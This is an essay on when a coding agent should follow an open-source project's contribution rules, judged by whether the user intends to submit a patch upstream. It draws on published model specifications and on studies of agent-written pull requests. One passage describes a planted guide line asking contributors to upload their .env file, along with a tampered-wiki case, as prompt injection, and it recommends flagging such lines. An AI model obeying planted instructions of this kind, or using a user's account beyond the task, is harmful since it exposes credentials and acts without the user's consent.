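# How a plan to contribute upstream makes a project's rules part of the user's task

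## What open-source projects ask of a patch, and whom each rule serves

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, run, copy and change its source code. Most open-source projects have an original public version, called upstream, and a small group of maintainers who decide what goes into it. Anyone else can change their own copy, but to get a change into upstream they have to send the maintainers a patch, which is a set of edits to the project's files. The maintainers usually also have contribution rules, which cover anything they ask of a patch beyond working code. They may want a signed agreement, a line in which the contributor vouches for the origin of the code, an entry in the project's list of changes, a licence notice at the top of each file, or a description of the change in a set format.

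A person who keeps a change private has no maintainer to satisfy. This matters for coding agents, the AI systems that read, edit and run code on a user's behalf, because users often assign a task without saying what they will do with the result. Suppose a user has copied a date-parsing library to their computer, notices that it reads "7 Oct 26" as a day in 1926, and asks an agent to fix the bug. The library's maintainers have a page of contribution rules, but the user says nothing about submitting the fix. Whether the agent should follow those rules depends on what the user means to do with the fix, and on what each rule achieves and for whom.

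### From a copy to a merged patch

On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, an outside contributor usually begins by making a fork, a copy of the project under their own account. GitHub's tutorial for newcomers, *Contributing to a project*, describes the remaining steps. The contributor clones the fork, which puts a working copy on their own computer, and opens a branch, a separate line of work inside that copy. After editing the files, they make a commit, a snapshot of the changes stored with a short message. The changes exist only on that computer until the contributor pushes the commit, which uploads it to the fork. The contributor then opens a pull request to propose the changes to the maintainers, who can see in it how the fork differs from upstream. The contributor also explains the reasons for the change, so that the project's owner can judge whether it is as useful to everyone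 as its author thinks.

The project then reviews the patch. The *Contributing* guide for python-dateutil, a Python library that handles dates, says that two outside services automatically test every pull request. A maintainer also reads the patch and may ask for changes. GitHub's *Contributing to open source* warns newcomers that this sometimes means rewriting substantial parts of the patch. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the patch into upstream, and other users get it with a later release.

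Some projects take patches by email, most famously the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A developer following *Posting patches*, in the kernel's documentation, puts each patch into a plain-text message and mails it to the maintainers of the affected part and to a public list. Preparing the patches can take a surprising amount of work, because kernel developers want a series of small, self-contained changes that a reviewer can check one at a time, and this series will almost never match the order in which the author worked.

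For the date fix, the private and public routes share most of these steps. The user needs a clone, an edit and probably a commit, and might push the commit to a fork as a backup. The routes first differ at the pull request, but several contribution rules apply to the commit message or the committed files. An agent that fixes the bug and commits the result has therefore already followed or ignored those rules before any step shows whether the user plans to submit the fix.

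The agent will probably have read a project's rules, even if the user has never heard of them. Contributing guides are usually kept in the repository (the project's folder of files and their history), so anyone who clones it gets them as well. Many repositories also include AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. According to the format's publishers, popular contents include guidelines for commit messages and pull requests.

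### The five rules

Open-source projects have few maintainers, and they have to maintain the code after its author has gone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which also sets terms for AI-written patches, describes the time of reviewers and maintainers as a scarce resource. Most contribution rules move some work from those few people to the many who send patches.

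Rules differ even among projects that do much the same thing, so the same repair to two-digit years would have to meet different requirements in each of three date libraries. Under the python-dateutil guide, which mentions no contributor agreement or sign-off, contributors write tests and a changelog file. Under the instructions for dateparser, another Python library, they run style checks and describe the change in their own words. Contributors to DateTime, a Perl library, describe their change for users in a file named Changes.

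A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract in which a contributor, or the contributor's employer, grants the project rights in the contribution. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, has an *Individual Contributor License Agreement* that includes this typical line: "You represent that you are legally entitled to grant the above license." According to its *ASF Contributor Agreements*, the foundation wants the terms of each contribution to be clear enough to defend a project in a legal dispute, and contributors keep the right to use their work elsewhere. It requires a CLA from maintainers and from people who send large contributions. It accepts small contributions under a clause of its standard licence, so a two-line date fix would probably need no signature.

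A broad enough CLA, signed from the start, can also save maintainers from having to ask contributors for permission to change the licence years later. In December 2017, the maintainers of python-dateutil switched from one licence to two for new contributions. Older code stayed under the old licence unless its author agreed to the change, and the project's contributor list now has a mark beside each person who did.

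The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) deals with provenance in a lighter way. It is a short statement by which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and the contributor makes it by adding a sign-off to the commit message:

`Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.com>`

Linus Torvalds (2004), who started the kernel, proposed this line in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission*, after the company SCO had claimed to own parts of the kernel's code. Rebutting SCO had involved searching mailing-list archives as far back as 1992. Torvalds wanted a record of where each patch came from and of everyone who had passed it on. Part of his reason was technical, since he wants to be able to reach the people who approved a change, as well as its author, when it causes problems. A day after his proposal, LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches* (2004) reported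 that the scheme had been adopted and described the certificate as a digital signature, which Torvalds had expressly said it was not. The sign-off is plain text that anyone could type. Like a signed CLA, it is an attestation, a statement that counts only because a particular person makes it. The kernel's maintainers do not merge code without one. Other projects have adopted the rule, including LTSI, a Linux Foundation project, which states in its *Signed-Off-By Process* that the purpose is to give every patch a clear chain of trust.

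A changelog is a project's list of what changed in each release. An entry for the running case might be:

`Fixed a bug where the parser put two-digit years in the wrong century. (gh pr #1234)`

The maintainers of python-dateutil keep a changelog to inform users and give credit. In its *Changelog* (2021), many of the one-line notes on parser bugs name the person who fixed the bug. A contributor can write such a note in a minute, but a maintainer needs much longer to reconstruct it at release time from dozens of merged patches.

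A licence header is a notice at the top of a source file that states who holds the copyright and under which licence the file is available. In the common SPDX notation, a standard way of writing licence information, the central line is:

`SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0`

REUSE, a set of licensing conventions for software projects, recommends such a header in every file where one is possible. REUSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the aim is licensing information that people can understand without ambiguity and machines can read. Any company that needs to check what it is shipping can then use a tool to compile a bill of materials, an inventory of the software's files and their licences. The date fix may not involve this rule. If the agent edits an existing file, the header is already there, and REUSE lets the contributor decide whether one changed line justifies a new copyright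 notice. But a new test file would need its own header in a project that follows the REUSE specification.

The last rule concerns the commit message. Many projects use Conventional Commits, a format that starts the message with a word for the type of change and, optionally, the part of the code:

`fix(parser): read two-digit years in the current century`

*ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) examined over 20 million commits in 6,500 open-source repositories and found that compliance with the conventional commit format increased over time. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes the numbering scheme behind the convention, in which "fix" raises the last part of the version number and "feat", for a new feature, raises the middle part. A release tool can therefore work out the next version by reading the first word of each message. *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language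 Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) starts from the problem that inconsistent messages make this hard, along with automatic changelogs. The Linux kernel has its own format, which puts the name of the subsystem first. The benefit there is partly clerical. *Submitting patches*, in the kernel documentation, tells contributors that the maintainer will thank them for a description that can go straight into the project's history.

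### What the rules are worth on a private copy

If the user never opens a pull request, a CLA does nothing for them, because it would grant rights to a project that receives no code. A sign-off is nearly as useless, since it certifies the right to submit code that the user isn't submitting. A company could use the sign-off line to record which employee approved a change, but a single user doesn't need that record.

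The changelog rule can be impossible to follow for a private patch. Contributors to python-dateutil put each entry in a small file named after the pull request's number, and the guide advises them to open the request first to get the number. A private patch has no pull request, so it has no number to use. An entry could still help if the user shares the modified library with colleagues, although a note in the team's own records would do as well. A licence header on a new file is also no use until the user passes the software on or scans it for licences.

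The commit message is different, because somebody has to carry a private fix over to each new upstream version. *Observing Custom Software Modifications* (Ramsauer, Lohmann and Mauerer, 2016) describes the upkeep of private patches on a fast-changing project as continuous and engineering-intensive. Three organisations in the case study *What to share, when, and where* (2022) were worried about the upkeep of internal forks, and the study advises keeping such a fork as close as possible to the community's version. Owners who put this work off risk missing security fixes. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) reports forks that still contained security holes already closed in another copy of the same code. These studies concern larger modifications than a repair to two-digit years, and one small patch will be easier to maintain. But the user who updates the library next spring will still want to know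 what the local change was for and whether upstream has since fixed the bug.

A commit message that states what changed and why helps its readers, but many messages leave this out. Raj and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of five open-source projects in which 44% of commit messages lacked essential information of this kind. The kernel's documentation lists the readers of these descriptions as maintainers and reviewers, distributors deciding whether an older version needs the fix, people looking for the cause of a bug, and users. People tracing bugs on a private team also benefit from clear wording, but they benefit less from the prefix `fix(parser):`, which mainly helps if the team's tools or habits depend on it. A coding agent may add the prefix anyway. In a random sample of 790 commits co-authored by the coding agent Claude Code, *Agentic Much?* counts 513 in the Conventional Commits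 format, though the figure does not show how many of the projects had asked for it.

The user with the two-digit years has not said which situation applies. For that fix, the five rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who benefits if the user submits the fix | Who benefits if it stays private | Cost of omission if submitted | Cost of omission if private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA | The project, which gets clear rights and a better defence in a dispute | Nobody | No merge, where the project requires a CLA for a patch of this size | None |
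| DCO sign-off | Maintainers, and anyone who later traces the patch | Nobody, unless a company uses the line for its own records | No merge in the kernel and in projects with the same rule | None |
| Changelog entry | Users who read release notes, the maintainer who would otherwise write the entry, and the contributor, who gets credit | Perhaps colleagues who share the modified copy | A request for changes, or extra work for a maintainer | Little or none |
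| Licence header | Maintainers, and companies that check the licences of what they ship | Only a user who later scans the code or passes it on | Possibly a failed check if the fix adds a file; usually nothing if it edits an existing one | None until the user shares or scans the code |
| Commit-message format | Reviewers, bug hunters and maintainers who automate releases | The user and the user's team, mostly from the clear wording | A request to reword, or a wrong version number | Time spent later working out why the change exists |

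## Why wanting a patch accepted gives the agent a reason to follow the project's rules

A user who wants the two-digit-year fix merged has to satisfy the library's maintainers. The agent takes its task from the user, so the user's plan to submit the fix gives the agent a reason to follow the contributing guide, even if the user has never read it.

### From the guide to the user's task

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then instructions from the user. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Text that a model gets through a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some to it. Coding agents read files with a tool, so a line such as "add a changelog entry"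 in a contributing guide reaches the agent as information about the project, and the agent has no duty to obey it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document for its Claude models, takes the same position. Claude's "principals", who include users, are those whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Documents and tool results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding what to do based on what its principals want. Both companies have a security reason for this caution, since anyone, including an attacker, can write text that an agent will later read.

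When maintainers write that every pull request needs a changelog entry, they are telling contributors that they will delay or reject a patch without one. The agent can use this information as it uses the library's documentation of a function, but it can also doubt it. If the guide is five years old and the last twenty merged patches had no changelog entries, the maintainers have probably stopped insisting on them.

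Now suppose the user says, "I'd like to send this upstream when it's done." OpenAI wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic says Claude should pay attention to a user's "final goals", the deeper motives behind a request. Its example is a user who asks for one bug fix but probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. The user with the date library has said more about their goal than the user in that example. They want the patch merged, so a correct fix is not enough if the pull request is closed without merging.

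The agent should follow the project's rules as a means to the user's goal. The user wants the maintainers to merge the fix, and they won't merge it without a changelog entry, so the agent should write one. The agent learns from the guide that the entry is required, much as a traveler learns from a timetable when a train leaves. If the user drops the plan to submit the fix, the maintainers still require an entry for merging, but the agent no longer has a reason to write it.

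This reasoning also fits OpenAI's limits on what a model may do unasked. A model may think about the user's long-term goals, but it should pursue goals only in ways that are "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". A model helping someone through a dispute with a colleague can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague. An instruction to prepare a patch for submission dictates a changelog entry if the maintainers refuse patches without one. If the fix will stay private, nothing the user has said dictates an entry, and an agent that writes one anyway because well-run projects keep changelogs has in a small way started to pursue a goal of its own.

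The user's plan therefore gives the agent a reason to meet a demand only if acceptance requires it. It gives no reason to take steps that might merely please the maintainers, such as tidying up a neighbouring function. No user would meet every possible demand to get a two-line fix merged, either. For each demand, the agent can check whether the maintainers would refuse or delay the patch without it. If they would, the agent still has to consider whether the user would want the patch merged on those terms.

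### Four demands in one guide

The date library's guide might tell contributors, in the same list and the same tone, to run the linter, add a line to the changelog, star the repository and upload their environment file. The test gives different results for these four instructions.

A linter is a program that checks code for style errors and common mistakes. Many projects run one automatically on every pull request, and a failure can block the merge. Running it beforehand takes seconds and affects only the user's working copy, so the agent can easily justify following a rule that requires it. The agent should still limit the linter's corrections to the lines it changed. Reformatting the whole library would bury a two-line fix in thousands of unrelated edits, and the maintainers might refuse the patch for that reason alone.

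The agent also has a reason to add a changelog line if the maintainers expect one. Often it can't be sure that they do, but a maintainer can easily delete an unneeded line, while a missing one could put the user through another round of review. So it makes sense for the agent to write the line even if it only moderately suspects that the maintainers want it.

A star on GitHub is a public bookmark, which many projects treat as a sign of popularity. Maintainers can judge a date fix without one, so acceptance does not require it. If the agent starred the project anyway, it would be using the user's account to make a public gesture that the user never asked for. If a bot closed every pull request from people who had not starred the project, starring would be a real condition of acceptance. Some users would resent that condition, so the agent should tell the user about it and let them decide.

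An environment file, usually called `.env`, stores a program's settings on one computer and often contains passwords and access keys. No one needs it to review a date parser, so a line requiring it is probably prompt injection, an attacker's attempt to get an agent to obey planted instructions. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page and added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. Although the user explicitly sent the model to that page, the model should point out the suspicious step and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. In the date library, the agent should leave the file alone and tell the user about the demand. This applies even if the maintainers sincerely want the file, because a user who wants a date fix merged has not thereby agreed to hand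 over passwords.

### Whether opening a repository delegates authority to its files

OpenAI says that users may implicitly delegate authority to the text that a tool returns. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act in line with any AGENTS or README files and with relevant code comments. On this account, a user who opens the date library and asks for a fix has already told the agent to follow the library's instruction files, whether or not they mean to submit the fix.

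Delegation describes well how teams use files like AGENTS.md in their own repositories. A team that writes one wants agents to follow it and would be annoyed to have to repeat its contents with every request. Delegation also covers much of what a private fix needs, such as the commands that build the library and run its tests. The means-to-an-end argument can justify those commands too, since the user wants working code, but less directly.

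However, the delegation has conditions. OpenAI wants models to ignore instructions in tool outputs that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and to follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. It should also consider how much the user knows about and controls the text containing the instruction. Someone else's library differs from a team's own repository in this respect, because the user with the date bug did not write the library's AGENTS.md and may not know it exists.

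OpenAI clarified this part of the document in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 editions, OpenAI mentions minor edits but no change to delegation.

If delegation depends on the user's intent, an agent still has to work out what the user intends. Whether the user wants it to follow a rule about pull requests depends mostly on whether there will be a pull request. Many contribution rules are conditional anyway. A rule about what to write in a pull request's description applies only to people who open one, so an agent could fully accept the rule's authority and still finish a private fix without doing anything about it.

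Anthropic's passages on documents and tool results make no exception for instruction files. A project's conventions could still count as what Anthropic calls background desiderata, meaning standards that a user expects without mentioning them. Its example is that Claude should not switch away from the programming language the user is working in. This would naturally extend to following the library's naming style in a private fix, since the user will have to read the code, but not to writing an entry for upstream's release notes.

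### Whether maintainers have a claim of their own

The maintainers have to read whatever the agent produces, without having been asked whether they want to. As third parties whose time this takes, they have a claim to the agent's consideration apart from the user's wish for their approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow their models to consider people other than those instructing them. Anthropic says Claude should give weight to the interests, but not the instructions, of some people who aren't its principals. When Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI includes third parties among the people whose likely preferences should guide how a model interprets its instructions.

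This claim has become more pressing as maintainers have marked more pull requests as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, low-value generated work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted 62 such pull requests opened in January 2026 and 335 in July, across 10,000 popular projects. It also cites earlier work that compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which people together exhaust a shared resource because each gains by using it. The resource most obviously at risk here is the maintainers' attention.

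The means-to-an-end argument has a gap when a user has an agent send patches to forty projects in the hope that three will merge them. Each refusal does the user almost no harm, so careless work may suit their purpose, while the maintainers of the other thirty-seven projects spend time on patches they never wanted. The user's goals then give the agent no reason to take more care, but the maintainers' interests do, and an agent that gives those interests any weight should at least raise the problem before it sends anything.

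Still, the agent should consider maintainers' interests without having to obey them. Because maintainers don't want their time wasted, the agent has a reason to test a patch and describe it honestly, even if the user doesn't care about either. That doesn't give it a reason to star the repository. Maintainers also have no such claim on the agent when the fix stays private, and their interests will seldom outweigh a user's explicit choice on a minor point. If the user says to leave out the changelog entry, the agent can mention that a maintainer may have to write it, and then leave it out.

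### Where the three accounts disagree

Under all three accounts, the agent should write a changelog entry for a submitted fix if the maintainers insist on one, and should not upload the environment file. The accounts differ on other cases.

| Case | Means to the user's end | Delegation to the project's files | Maintainers' own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix stays private, and AGENTS.md sets a commit-message prefix | Add it only if it helps the user | Add it | No reason to add it |
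| The user submits the fix, and the maintainers write missing changelog entries themselves | Optional | Write the entry | Write the entry, to save a maintainer the work |
| The guide tells contributors to star the repository | Leave it to the user | Ignore it as unrelated to the task, or ask | No reason to do it |
| The user wants to send forty careless patches | No objection if refusals cost the user nothing | No objection unless the files forbid it | Raise the problem before sending anything |

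An agent that adds the project's prefix to a private commit message out of deference to the project does no harm. The same deference causes more trouble when the project's demands are larger. The agent might write a changelog file for a pull request that will never exist, or interrupt the user to ask about a contributor agreement for code that will never leave their computer. Delegation explains why these would be mistakes only if the agent also considers what the user plans to do.

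The forty patches are a more serious matter, and the means-to-an-end argument leads to the wrong answer about them. It explains why a project's rules become part of the user's task, but it does not cover everything an agent owes the people who receive its work. The gap rarely matters for a user who wants to contribute one good fix, because careful work serves both the user and the maintainers.

### Whether following the rules gets patches merged

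The argument also assumes that maintainers consider whether contributors followed the rules when deciding whether to merge a patch. If they merged patches regardless, wanting a patch accepted would give an agent no reason to follow the rules.

The largest relevant study, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71% of them. The merge rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex raised the average because it wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests. The merge rate for the other four agents together was about 51%.

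The study did not measure whether the more successful agents followed project rules more closely. Differences in the type of work do not fully explain the gap in merge rates, since maintainers merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 42% of Copilot's. But the agents may have worked on different projects, and their users may have taken different amounts of care before submitting. The pull requests also come from a dataset that other researchers described in 2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since then.

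Automated checks provide somewhat better evidence. Ehsani and colleagues counted the test, style and project-specific checks that each pull request failed at its last commit. Each additional failure was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a pull request with an average chance of merging, one more failure would mean a drop from 71% to about 68%, and further failures would lower it more. The failed checks may not have caused the refusals, because bad code tends both to fail checks and to put off reviewers. Still, the association fits the advice to run the project's linter before submitting.

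The same researchers randomly sampled 600 rejected pull requests, stratified by agent, to find out why maintainers had turned them down. They could still open 562, and assigned each of those a single main reason for rejection. The two annotators agreed only moderately on the first 50 cases, then revised their categories and agreed closely on the next 50.

Of the 562 pull requests, the largest group, 228, closed without any meaningful human response. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Only 4 had licence problems, a category that includes unsigned CLAs, and 2 targeted the wrong branch, which also breaks a contribution rule. Together these 6 make up about 1% of the total. Some of the 99 failed checks may also have enforced contribution rules, but counting all of them would raise the share only to 19%.

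These figures can understate how much contribution rules matter, because a rule that nearly everyone follows leads to few rejections. Rejection counts also include only the breaches that nobody repaired. When a maintainer asks for a signed CLA and the contributor signs it the same afternoon, the project merges the patch, which then never enters a sample of rejections. The same happens when an agent adds a missing changelog entry after a review comment, or when a maintainer rewrites a commit message.

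The method hides other cases too. Because it gives each pull request one main reason, a patch that duplicated earlier work and also lacked a sign-off would count only as a duplicate. No one can tell what role the rules played in the 228 pull requests that closed without a human response, because a maintainer who saw an empty description might have moved on without replying.

There is weak evidence that breaking a project's rules does little harm to a patch's chances if the breach is fixed during review. Ehsani and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between the number of review comments on a pull request and whether maintainers merged it. If requests for changes usually led to rejection, the number of comments would probably matter. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not separate comments about contribution rules from comments about the code.

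In the study of AI slop, by contrast, maintainers often cited their rules. Raskin and colleagues searched the 10,000 projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from just 76 projects. Maintainers merged 11 of them, and half of the unmerged ones closed within about six and a half hours.

The researchers then recorded every reason that a maintainer or bot gave in the discussion, so one pull request could have several. Maintainers cited a breach of the contribution guidelines in 88 of the 1,779 pull requests that the researchers could still read, and bots did so in 79. The two groups may overlap, so the share is between 5% and 9%. The breaches included ignoring the project's pull request template, coding style or commit-message format. In another 141 cases, maintainers cited a violation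 of the project's policy on AI-written code.

In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason. Most of these came from two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python library Click, which account for about 42% of the sample. Without those two, maintainers cited the guidelines in about 8% of cases, well above the 1% in the other study, partly because the researchers could record more than one reason. A tired maintainer may also find it easier to point to a missing template than to explain what is wrong with the code.

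Even so, the slop study cannot show how much compliance improves a patch's chances, because it covers only pull requests that had already annoyed a maintainer enough to get the label and doesn't compare them with similar patches that followed the rules. Compliance alone was clearly not enough for these pull requests. Two-thirds linked to a related issue, as many projects ask contributors to do, but maintainers still closed nearly all of them.

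The premise therefore holds more strongly for some rules than for others. If a project refuses every patch without a signed CLA or a sign-off, compliance is necessary, however rarely a missing signature appears in the rejection counts. For changelog entries and message formats, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that breaking a rule sometimes contributes to a rejection and more often adds a round of review. Such mistakes may now be riskier for first-time contributors. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which merge rates fell in 2025, and fell more for one-time contributors.

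An agent that wants to get the user's fix merged should look for an existing pull request for the same problem before it works on the changelog. Duplicates made up a quarter of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues could classify, and maintainers in the slop study cited duplication 76 times. If someone else has already submitted a repair for two-digit years, maintainers will probably reject the user's patch however well the agent has followed the guide.

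## How an agent can tell whether the user means to submit the change

The user who wants "7 Oct 26" read correctly may not say what they plan to do with the fix. The agent then has to infer the plan from the conversation, the repository and the change. The user's words are by far the best evidence. Much of the evidence in the repository comes from defaults and habits, and some settings that look like preparation for a pull request are present in nearly every fork.

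An agent can judge a signal by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the signal is among users who plan to submit their work divided by how common it is among users who don't. A ratio of 3 means the signal is three times as common among users who plan to submit. If the ratio is 1, the agent learns nothing about the user's plan from the signal, even if every user who plans to submit shows it.

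### The user's words

A user who writes "Fix the two-digit years and open a PR against the main project" almost certainly wants to submit the change upstream. "Open a PR" on its own is less clear, because many teams use pull requests inside their own copy of a project, and a user at a company may mean one that only colleagues will see. The agent can check where the team's earlier pull requests went. If colleagues opened and merged the last thirty in the company's copy, the next one probably belongs there too.

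"Fix issue 412" is weaker evidence that the user means to submit the change. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests, and the number could come from upstream's list or the company's own. The agent should first check whether upstream's issue 412 is about two-digit years. Even if it is, the user may have given the number only because it was the quickest way to describe the bug. People who hit a bug in a library tend to search for it and find the issue, whether they want to fix it for everyone or just get on with their work.

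Some evidence links working from issues to contributing. Among 1,131 GitHub projects, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2019) found in *What the Fork* that a larger share of forks tried to contribute where more outside pull requests linked to an issue. In their model, the odds were about six times as high in a project where every outside pull request linked to an issue as in one where none did. But this compares projects rather than people, and because the researchers counted issue links only in pull requests, they can't say how many people worked from an issue and didn't submit the result.

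The phrase "for our internal build" suggests that the user does not mean to submit the change, but it establishes only where the code will go first. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) describes a small bug fix that his team had already used in production when he tried to send it to Godot, a game engine. It was one of roughly 60 to 80 improvements that the team had built and tested in its own copy. An agent that had worked on that fix might well have been told only about the internal build.

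An agent can often learn more from remarks about the people who will read the patch. A user who says "keep it small so they'll take it" is almost certainly thinking of the maintainers. "Clean it up a bit" is less clear, because the user could want to satisfy the maintainers, colleagues or their own taste.

### Earlier turns and standing instructions

A user who explained the plan an hour ago won't expect to repeat it with each request, so the agent should look back through the conversation and give the most weight to the latest statement. If the user first talked about sending the fix upstream and then says "let's just get it working here for now", the plan may be on hold or abandoned, and the agent shouldn't treat the earlier remark as current.

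The agent should also separate the user's plan from what other people want. If the user mentions reporting the bug and being told "patches welcome", a submission is somewhat more likely, because the user has been in touch with the maintainers. But the reply itself is weak evidence that the user plans to submit a patch. De Icaza calls it a semi-joking, semi-exasperated stock answer that maintainers gave while mostly knowing that no patch would come.

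Many coding agents also load a file of personal instructions for all the user's projects. A line such as "I send fixes back where I can" is good evidence that the user often contributes upstream, while "never push to a public server" suggests strongly that they don't want to submit the change immediately. These lines can become outdated, though, and the user may have written them with another project in mind, or a company may have written the file for all its staff. In each of these cases, a specific remark in the current conversation should outweigh the general instruction.

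### The state of the repository

In Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, a remote is a named address for another copy of the repository. Contributors conventionally call their own fork `origin` and the original project `upstream`. An agent that finds both names might conclude that the user has prepared to contribute.

GitHub's command-line tool sets up an `upstream` remote by default. According to GitHub's *gh-repo-clone* (2026), cloning a fork with the tool adds the parent project as `upstream` unless the user passes `--no-upstream`. The tool also makes the parent the default remote repository. If the user clones first and forks later, the tool by default makes the new fork `origin` and renames the old `origin` to `upstream` (GitHub's *gh-repo-fork*, 2026). If a user ran either command, the `upstream` remote shows only that they have a fork.

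Someone who added the remote by hand may have done so to receive updates. Owners of private patches need a connection to upstream at least as much as contributors do. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,820 long-lived forks of popular GitHub projects and found 414 that had each pulled changes from upstream more than 1,000 times and still ran more than ten days behind on average. In the median fork of the whole study, only about 7% of the commits made since forking ever appeared in a pull request to upstream.

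The fork is a better signal, since an outside contributor on GitHub normally needs one. But people also make forks as backups or bookmarks. The lack of a fork is weak evidence too, because the user can create one in seconds after finishing the fix, and a kernel developer who sends patches by email never needs one. Some forks are also not recorded as forks by the hosting service. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) found that researchers could overlook a significant number by counting only the recorded ones.

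If the user's copy already has twenty patches that nobody sent upstream, the next one will probably stay there too. In 86% of the pairs of fork and original project that Zhu and colleagues examined, more than half of the fork's commits never appeared in a pull request. Some of that code may have reached other copies by another route. *Reuse and Maintenance Among Divergent Forks* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarises research in which divergent forks that shared code mostly did so directly through Git. The 86% figure describes established forks with at least ten stars and 100 commits of their own, so it has little bearing on a fork the user has just made.

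The remaining repository signals are easier to compare side by side.

| Signal | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to push directly to upstream | The user is probably a maintainer | A company may give all its staff access to every project it owns |
| A branch name such as `fix-412-two-digit-years` | The user is working from an issue | An editor or the agent itself chose the name, or the number comes from a company's list |
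| A branch that starts from upstream's newest code | The user may want a patch that fits the current version | A fresh clone normally starts there anyway |
| A branch that starts from an older release | The user wants to repair the version they run | The maintainers may still accept fixes for that release |
| Merged commits under the user's email address | The user has contributed before and knows the process | They may have done so for a former employer |
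| A setting or script that adds sign-offs | The user contributes to some project that requires them | The setting may cover all the user's repositories, or serve a company's records |
| A private mirror, meaning a non-public copy that follows upstream | The work will stay inside the company, at least at first | The company may test fixes there before sending them out |

An agent can usually look up push rights through the hosting service, and it should never test them by trying to push.

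Past commits are probably the most useful evidence about an outside contributor's intent, but only if they went to the same project. Fung, Aurum and Tang, in *Social Forking in Open Source Software*, examined nine heavily forked JavaScript projects on GitHub in November 2011. About 16% of the developers who had forked them had contributed something, and only 5% of those contributors had done so in more than one of the nine. The 5% figure may understate how many contribute to several projects, because it excludes work outside the sample. A lack of past commits is weaker evidence, because every contributor has a first patch and many people commit under several addresses.

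### The nature of the change

A fix to how the library handles two-digit years would help anyone who uses it. A change that makes the parser accept one company's invoice codes would help almost nobody outside that company, so the user is less likely to submit it. This inference is reasonable when the agent has no better evidence, but it is easy to give it too much weight.

Most published figures describe changes that people did submit. Zhu and colleagues had a language model sort 30,000 pull requests from the most popular forks in their study, and 36% were bug fixes. Fung and colleagues found 43% in a much older sample. Neither figure is the chance that someone who fixes a bug will submit the fix. To get a likelihood ratio, the agent would also need to know how common bug fixes are among changes that stay private. If 40% of submitted changes and 30% of private ones were bug fixes, the ratio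 would be only 1.3.

Before people began sending him AI-assisted pull requests, de Icaza used to browse the forks of SwiftTerm, his library for terminal windows, to find out what problems users were having. He found many patches that users had written for real faults but never submitted, even though the faults were general enough to matter upstream. Most of these patches were poor, so he wrote his own fixes for the benefit of all his users.

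Company-specific code doesn't prove that the user means to keep the change private, either. About 7% of the pull requests in the newer study were customisations for a particular platform or project. Some users don't realise how specific their change is, and others want the maintainers to take over its upkeep.

Unlike all these signals, the project's contributing guide is evidence about the project rather than the user. Everyone who clones the date library gets the same file, whatever they plan to do, so its likelihood ratio is 1. At most, a welcoming guide might suggest that the project attracts more contributors than average, which would slightly raise the agent's starting estimate for all the project's users. The guide becomes evidence about a particular user only when that user does something with it, such as pasting its checklist into the conversation.

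### How often forks send changes back

Before weighing any signals, the agent needs some idea of how common submission is. Several studies offer figures, but they count different things.

Fung and colleagues found that 14% of 7,789 forks made directly from the nine projects they studied had been used to offer a contribution by November 2011. They suggested that the owners of the other forks may have been learning or experimenting. The nine projects were among the most heavily forked on GitHub, and popular projects probably collect more idle forks than others.

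Zhou and colleagues quote the 14% as a share of active forks, although the original count covered all direct forks. Their 2019 sample included only forks with at least one commit of their own. The share of those forks whose owners tried to contribute ranged from almost none in some projects to almost all in others, and it tended to be lower in projects with more forks. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, a 2020 follow-up by the same researchers (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner), cites earlier large studies in which around half of GitHub forks never got any code into the original project. That half would include forks whose owners tried to contribute and failed.

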